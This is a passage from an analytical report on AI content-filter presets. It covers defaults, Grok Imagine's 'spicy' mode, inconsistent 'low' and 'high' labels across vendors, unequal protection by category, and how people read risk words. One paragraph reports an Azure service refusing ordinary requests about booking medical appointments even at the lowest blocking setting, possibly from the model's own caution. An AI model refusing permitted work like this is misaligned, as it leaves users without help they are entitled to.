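Sky's change had a much larger effect. The 3% figure comes from Advanced Television's *Sky Broadband Shield now default* (2015). Sky, citing Ofcom, reported that 70% of the customers it contacted later had some form of filtering, including the 62% with parental controls. ISPreview's *Do 7 out of 10 Sky Broadband Users Really Censor Adult Sites?* (2015) points out that these customers hadn't previously made a choice. They were therefore probably more passive than average, which helps explain why take-up across all of Sky's customers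 was only 30–40%. Even so, a difference between Sky's families and BT's can't explain the jump in take-up within Sky.

The contrast between the two methods is probably the most useful result for AI. Customers who saw a pre-ticked box on a setup screen were still being asked whether they wanted the filter, and most declined it. Sky turned its filter on for customers who never answered. A developer who omits the safety setting from an API request is in much the same position as those Sky customers, because the default applies without anyone asking.

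Take-up rates alone don't show whether people wanted the filter. Where take-up is high, some households may never have tried to open a blocked site. Where it is low, some may not have known the filter was available. In Ofcom's 2015 survey, only 57% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 knew that their provider offered filters, and 26% used them. Nearly all the users found them useful. Many parents who didn't use them gave reasons such as preferring to talk to their children or trusting them to be sensible.

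### What is known about AI filters

Vendors don't appear to have published how many developers loosen, tighten or remove an AI system's filter, though they could easily count this because the chosen level is usually sent with the request or stored in the customer's settings. There also appear to be no representative surveys of developers or systematic counts of public code that measure it.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The images that Schramowski and colleagues got from lexica.art in 2022 suggest that the site's operators had chosen to run without Stable Diffusion's safety checker for every visitor. This is only one site, so it doesn't show how common the practice was.

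Searching public code for lines that disable a filter would help show how developers respond to defaults, but the results would be hard to interpret. Developers who keep the default often write no line for it, so a search would mostly find those who changed it. Some of those lines will have been copied from tutorials. A line that sets Gemini's filters to Block none has little effect on a model whose default is already Off. The code for commercial apps, which probably have most of the users, is rarely public.

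Google has the data for a much better study of how defaults affect developers. When it stopped applying filters by default to new versions of Gemini 1.5 in September 2024, many developers presumably moved existing apps to the new versions. Google could compare the filter levels those apps used before and after the move. If most developers never set a level either before or after, the default determined how much filtering their apps had.

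### Grok Imagine's "spicy" mode

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which turns text and images into short videos. *Elon Musk's Grok Imagine Adds 'Spicy Mode' For Generating Sexualised AI Content* (Kanchwala, 2025) describes "spicy" as one of four animation styles, with results that ranged from people in bikinis to full nudity. Spicy wasn't the default. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, users had to turn on a mode for adult content in the settings before the option appeared, and Grok didn't offer it for photos they uploaded.

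Even so, the tool's limits were unclear. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that users could generate nudity with slight difficulty, and that the tool allowed many images of celebrities but refused to show President Trump pregnant. EPIC and 13 other groups asked US authorities to investigate, warning that the tool could produce nudes resembling specific people even without an uploaded photo. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), cited laws on intimate images made without consent, unfair trade practices and children's privacy.

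The problem became much more prominent in January 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom could fine X up to a tenth of its global revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. xAI also pledged to improve its safeguards, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

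The evidence doesn't show that spicy mode was to blame for all of this. If the January images started as photographs of real people, they may not have come from spicy mode, since Grok hadn't offered it for uploaded photos the previous August. What Grok would do for anyone who asked may have mattered more than spicy mode. To separate the two, xAI would have to show how many users turned on adult content and how many of the harmful images came from them.

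The case illustrates why offering a level and making it the default can cause different harms. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate will look for the setting, so keeping it off by default does little to protect the classmate. Withholding the capability would do more. The default matters most for users who would never look for such content and either don't want to see it or are too young for it. A name like "spicy" might also encourage undecided people, who could take it as a sign that the company considers such images a normal use of the product, but nobody seems to have tested this.

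### Why developers may react differently

One hypothesis is that developers abandon strict defaults more readily than permissive ones, because wrongly blocked content causes an error in their app, while harmful content that gets through usually causes nothing they can see.

In an app with 10,000 requests a day, the hypothetical medium filter from the section on cut points blocks about 30 harmless requests and eight harmful ones, and misses two harmful ones. The developer sees about 38 failed requests, most of them harmless, and perhaps some complaints. Switching to the loose level cuts the failures to about eight a day. Misses rise from two to five, but the developer may never learn of them because those replies arrive normally. If the filter had been off from the start, all ten harmful requests would have gone through, and the developer would have seen no errors that might have led them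 to turn it on.

Other research on defaults suggests that a preset may have limited influence on developers. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that a default had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide, and a developer with a failing app has good reason to stop and think about the filter. A default's effect can also wear off. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised long-run savings less than earlier work had suggested, partly because many employees later opted out of automatic increases in their contributions.

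Sky's customers are a partial counterexample. They could also see when something was blocked, and Sky offered to turn the filter off the first time they tried to open a filtered site, yet most still had it on when Ofcom counted. But a parent may be glad to see a site blocked, while a developer has to explain to a paying customer why the app returned nothing.

Some developers also have strong reasons to tighten a filter. A bank or a school supplier could lose far more from one offensive reply that makes the news than from a month of failed requests. The hypothesis therefore fits small developers better than large, cautious companies. Vendors could test it by checking whether customers who loosen a filter tend to do so soon after several blocked requests.

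## Whether the labels describe the risk honestly

Most preset labels correctly show which of a product's levels are stricter, but they reveal little about how much risk remains at each level. A few get even the order wrong. As of June 2026, for example, Microsoft's documentation describes the strictest severity threshold on Azure as the "least restrictive."

Weak, medium, strong and max form an ordinal scale, which ranks the levels without showing how far apart they are. An ordinal label can be accurate but uninformative. Users can't tell from "strong" how many unsafe images will remain, but the label doesn't give them a false figure either. A misleading label is worse, because it leads a sensible reader to believe something untrue. Users could be wrong about which end of the scale is strict, what the filter measures, whether a level protects everyone equally, or whether the top level stops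 everything.

### Which end is strict?

"High" is the strictest filter strength on Amazon Bedrock but the most permissive severity threshold on Azure. Both uses make sense, because Amazon's label describes how strong the filter is, while Azure's describes how severe content must be before the filter blocks it.

The label "low" causes the same trouble. It means less filtering in OpenAI's image API but more in Microsoft's guide to Windows AI (copy of May 2026), which covers models that Windows apps can use. Microsoft's default level, medium, allows content with severity up to 3, while low allows only 0 and 1. A developer who moved from OpenAI's service to Microsoft's and kept the setting at "low" would go from the more lenient of OpenAI's two levels to the stricter of Microsoft's two.

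| Setting and date of page | "Low" | "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock filter strength, undated | Most lenient blocking level | Strictest |
| Azure severity threshold, June 2026 | Strictest | Most lenient blocking level |
| Azure portal, April and May 2026 | "Lowest blocking": most lenient blocking level | "Highest blocking": strictest |
| Windows AI, May 2026 | Stricter than the default | Not available |
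| OpenAI GPT Image, November 2026 | More lenient than the default | No such level |

Microsoft mixes the two systems. In its overview of guardrails and its guide to severity levels (both June 2026), it correctly explains that the Low threshold flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. But it then calls Low the least restrictive and High the most restrictive. Its February 2025 instructions correctly described Low as the most restrictive and High as the least.

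Microsoft also gives backwards advice in its guide to creating guardrails (June 2026). It tells developers to start with a restrictive filter by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and adjust downward later. A developer who followed this literally would start with the most lenient level and make the filter stricter with every adjustment.

The mistake may come from the Azure portal, where customers change these settings, because its labels run in the opposite direction to the documentation's. Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, a training exercise (copy of May 2026), has learners raise each filter to "Highest blocking". According to the exercise, the filter may then block the question "What should I do if I cut myself?", which should get an ordinary answer at the default level. A customer's forum post, Mujtaba's *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist"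 despite content filters* (2026), describes "Lowest blocking" as stopping only high-severity content. So "High" in the documentation and "Highest blocking" in the portal are opposite ends of one scale. The portal's wording is clearer because it specifies that "highest" refers to the amount of blocking.

Infobip, which sells messaging software to businesses, has a similar problem. It presents its levels as a measure of the filter's sensitivity, but the filter is least sensitive at High. Low catches mildly inappropriate language, while High catches only explicitly harmful language.

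Some products describe their settings clearly. In the code for Windows AI, the setting's name includes "MaxAllowedSeverityLevel", which makes it fairly clear that Low allows nothing above low severity. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains that, on a threshold from 0 to 1, a value of 0.1 or 0.2 is safer but may block harmless content, while 0.8 or 0.9 is riskier because the filter may miss harmful content.

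A slider's direction can also affect whether people accept it. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver et al., 2023) compares two sliders for abusive language. With Intel's Bleep, users chose how much aggression to allow, including "most" or "all" of it, and many people online were outraged. A similar slider on the streaming site Twitch let users choose how much aggression to filter out and drew no such reaction. The researchers suggest that the framing may explain the difference.

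### How likely or how bad?

In the Gemini API, as of October 2026, a filter set to block only "high" content blocks what it rates as most likely to be unsafe. A developer could easily assume that it blocks the most harmful material instead. Suppose the filter gives Google's example sentence "The robot punched me" a medium probability of being unsafe and its other example, "The robot slashed me up", a low one. The "Block some" setting would then block the first sentence and allow the second, although most readers would probably find the second worse.

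Google warns developers about this in its guide, but the level names don't reflect it. It's also unclear what "Block most" blocks most of. The setting doesn't block most replies, and Google's definition doesn't guarantee that it blocks most harmful ones.

Severity labels can also mislead by presenting harmless content as harmful. Microsoft describes low-severity content as "mild harmful material", but its examples include a request for advice from someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. Pictures of a "No Hate Speech" campaign count as low-severity hate. A developer who picks the strictest level for a support service might expect it to block mild abuse, and discover only later that it also blocks requests for help.

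Jhaver et al. provide the closest evidence on how users understand such controls. They interviewed 24 social media users, who tried several filters on a mock news feed of 30 comments. Twenty of the comments were toxic, five at each of four degrees of toxicity. One slider removed the most toxic comments first, while another removed toxic comments at random. Moving either slider up one level removed five comments. The first slider removed all five of the worst comments, while the second would leave between three and four of them on average.

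In one study, participants often couldn't tell what the levels of a slider for filtering comments meant or how they differed. One participant saw little difference between levels 1 and 2, or between 4 and 5, and thought three levels would be enough. Examples of what each level removed helped many participants, though one pointed out that users would then have to read the comments they wanted to avoid. This was a small study of a mock-up, and the researchers note that its design may partly explain why adjacent levels seemed alike. But participants had the same kind of labels as users of AI filters, and they could watch the feed change as they moved the slider, which many users of AI products can't do.

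### One level, unequal protection

The name of a preset is the same for every kind of harm, but the protection isn't. These are some of the results from Schramowski and colleagues, as the share of images that their classifiers flagged:

| Category of prompt | No guidance | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Harassment | 34% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
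| Violence | 43% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Shocking | 52% | 30% | 20% | 13% |

Max left as many flagged images for violent prompts as Medium did for sexual ones, partly because violent prompts produced more flagged images to begin with. Strong also removed a smaller share of flagged images for violent prompts (about 60%) than for sexual and self-harm prompts (about 75%). The classifiers may wrongly flag more harmless images in some categories than in others, so the true gaps could be smaller or larger.

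Protection can also depend on whom a picture shows. Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body". When the model ran without guidance, a classifier detected exposed genitals in over 75% of the images for Japan, compared with 35% across all the countries. The researchers trace this to the training data, where 90% of the 100 pictures that best matched "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries.

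With the Strong preset, the share fell to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% overall, so guidance removed most of the gap. The remaining difference of under three points could be due to chance, since there were only 100 images for Japan. The order of the countries is better evidence that some bias survived, because countries with more nude images before guidance still tended to have more afterwards (rank correlation 0.52). Schramowski and colleagues conclude that Strong doesn't fully remove the bias. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of its training data. The bias was smaller but still present, and combining the filtered data with guidance worked better than either alone.

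The filtering services that Hartmann and colleagues tested were especially likely to miss implicit hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people, yet they also wrongly flagged harmless text about the same group. A single label such as "medium" can therefore hide the fact that one group gets less protection from abuse and has more of its own posts blocked.

### What "max" and "most" leave out

Schramowski and colleagues write that strong enough settings, such as Max, can "drive the generation of inappropriate content to zero", but Yu and Moon later got unsafe images even at Max. Max is only the highest of the four presets, but the name could easily suggest complete protection.

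Even the strictest level, "Block most", lets through everything the filter rates as negligible, including harmful content it fails to recognise. AWS words its description of Amazon Bedrock more carefully, saying that raising the filter strength makes the filter more likely to catch harmful content. This is accurate for levels that are only ranked, and it doesn't commit AWS to a particular detection rate.

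Microsoft says in a training exercise that Azure's default filters "will disallow most harmful content". In the test by Hu and colleagues, the default medium level caught most harmful prompts but only 35% of harmful replies. Even the strictest level missed about a third of harmful replies.

A lenient label can also overstate how permissive a service is. Mujtaba chose "Lowest blocking" for violence and self-harm, but the service still refused ordinary requests about booking medical appointments. People replying in the thread suggested several causes, including the model's own caution, and one reported that moving to another data-centre region had solved the problem. Mujtaba could reasonably have expected few refusals at the lowest level of blocking, but the label covers only one of several safeguards.

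### How people read words for risk

Researchers have studied words for risk much more thoroughly in climate science and medicine than in generative AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses seven phrases to express probability, such as "virtually certain" for a probability above 99%.

*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) compared the IPCC's probability phrases with their numerical equivalents in an experiment with members of the public. People read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their readings varied with their ideology and views on climate change. Showing the phrase and the number together made readings more accurate and consistent, regardless of people's views.

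Showing numbers alongside the IPCC's phrases brought only a limited improvement in a later study of about 10,000 people in 24 countries. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of participants interpreted the phrases as the IPCC did, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

Medicine has a closer parallel to presets, because the European Union recommended a fixed scale of five terms for the side effects of drugs. In a national survey about the leaflets that come with medicines, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) asked 1,003 adults in England whether they would expect to get a side effect described in these terms. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, give the results:

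| Term | Official meaning | People who thought the side effect likely or very likely |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 51.9% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 45.0% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | 4.1% |

Each boundary between the terms is ten times the next, but people's expectations dropped sharply between "common" and "uncommon" and changed little elsewhere, as if there were only two levels. Nearly half thought they would probably get a "common" side effect, although it affects at most one person in ten.

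*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials that described a risk to people with either a word or a number. On average, people's estimates were about 35 percentage points higher with the word "common" than with the number, and about 10 points higher with "rare". Even in the groups that saw numbers, only between 9% and 50% of people gave the correct probability. In a trial of 120 patients taking statins that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the average estimate for a rare side effect was 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with the number, both far above the official maximum of 0.1%.

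In a trial with 339 people, combining a word with a number raised people's estimates of how likely each side effect of a cancer drug was, though only four of the differences were statistically significant. This fits the climate results. People's estimates improve when a number is added to a vague word, but adding a vague word to a number can make them worse.

How far these findings apply to safety presets is uncertain. People probably also give their own meanings to words like "medium" and can't tell how large the steps between levels are. But while patients overestimated the danger, someone who reads "strong" might overestimate the protection. Most of the drug trials also used imaginary prescriptions and members of the public, while a developer choosing a preset can test it first. An experiment could settle the question by showing people the level names and asking how many of 100 harmful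 requests they expect each level to stop.

### Publishing error rates

Vendors could themselves publish how much harmful content each level misses and how much harmless content it blocks, for every category. Figures from Hu and colleagues show that Azure's strictest level wrongly blocks a far larger share of replies than of prompts. A developer who saw those figures might well choose different levels for prompts and replies, but the label "low" gives no reason to do so.

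Vendors mostly leave this work to customers. Google advises developers to test carefully, and Microsoft advises them to repeat their measurements after every change. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to offer more guidance on choosing thresholds and to be more open about their services' limitations.

Mistral AI reports that its moderation service has a recall of 0.7 to 1.0 on an internal test set, depending on the category of content, so it misses up to 30% of the content it should catch. Its precision, the share of flagged content that breaks the rules, ranges from 0.8 to 1.0. These ranges are more useful than a label, but they don't show which categories do worst. Precision also depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful, so customers with mostly harmless traffic should expect a lower figure. The share of harmless content wrongly blocked in each category would be more useful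 to them.

Error rates depend on the traffic, as vendors could fairly point out. The Perspective API's wrong-block rate, for instance, varied widely between the collections that Hartmann and colleagues used, so a customer who relied on one figure could be badly wrong about their own app. Rates on a fixed public test set would still let customers compare levels, products and versions of the same filter, just as official fuel-consumption figures help car buyers although few people drive exactly as the test does. Because results can differ so much between collections, vendors should report rates for each of several test sets instead of one average.

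Vendors could train their filters on a public test set. An outside organisation could reduce this problem by keeping part of the set secret and running the tests itself. It would also have to record how severe each item is, since Amazon's filter and Azure's aren't designed to block the same things.

The other serious objection is that the figures might help attackers, who could look up the category with the most misses and concentrate on it. This is a good reason to withhold details for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, but a much weaker one for insults or nudity. A miss rate doesn't reveal which wording gets through, and attackers can already find that out by trying different prompts. Google AI Studio shows users the category and probability rating of content it has blocked, which is more help to someone rewording a prompt than an average miss rate.

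Neither objection applies to labels that are backwards, because Microsoft could correct its descriptions of Low and High without running any tests or revealing anything to attackers.
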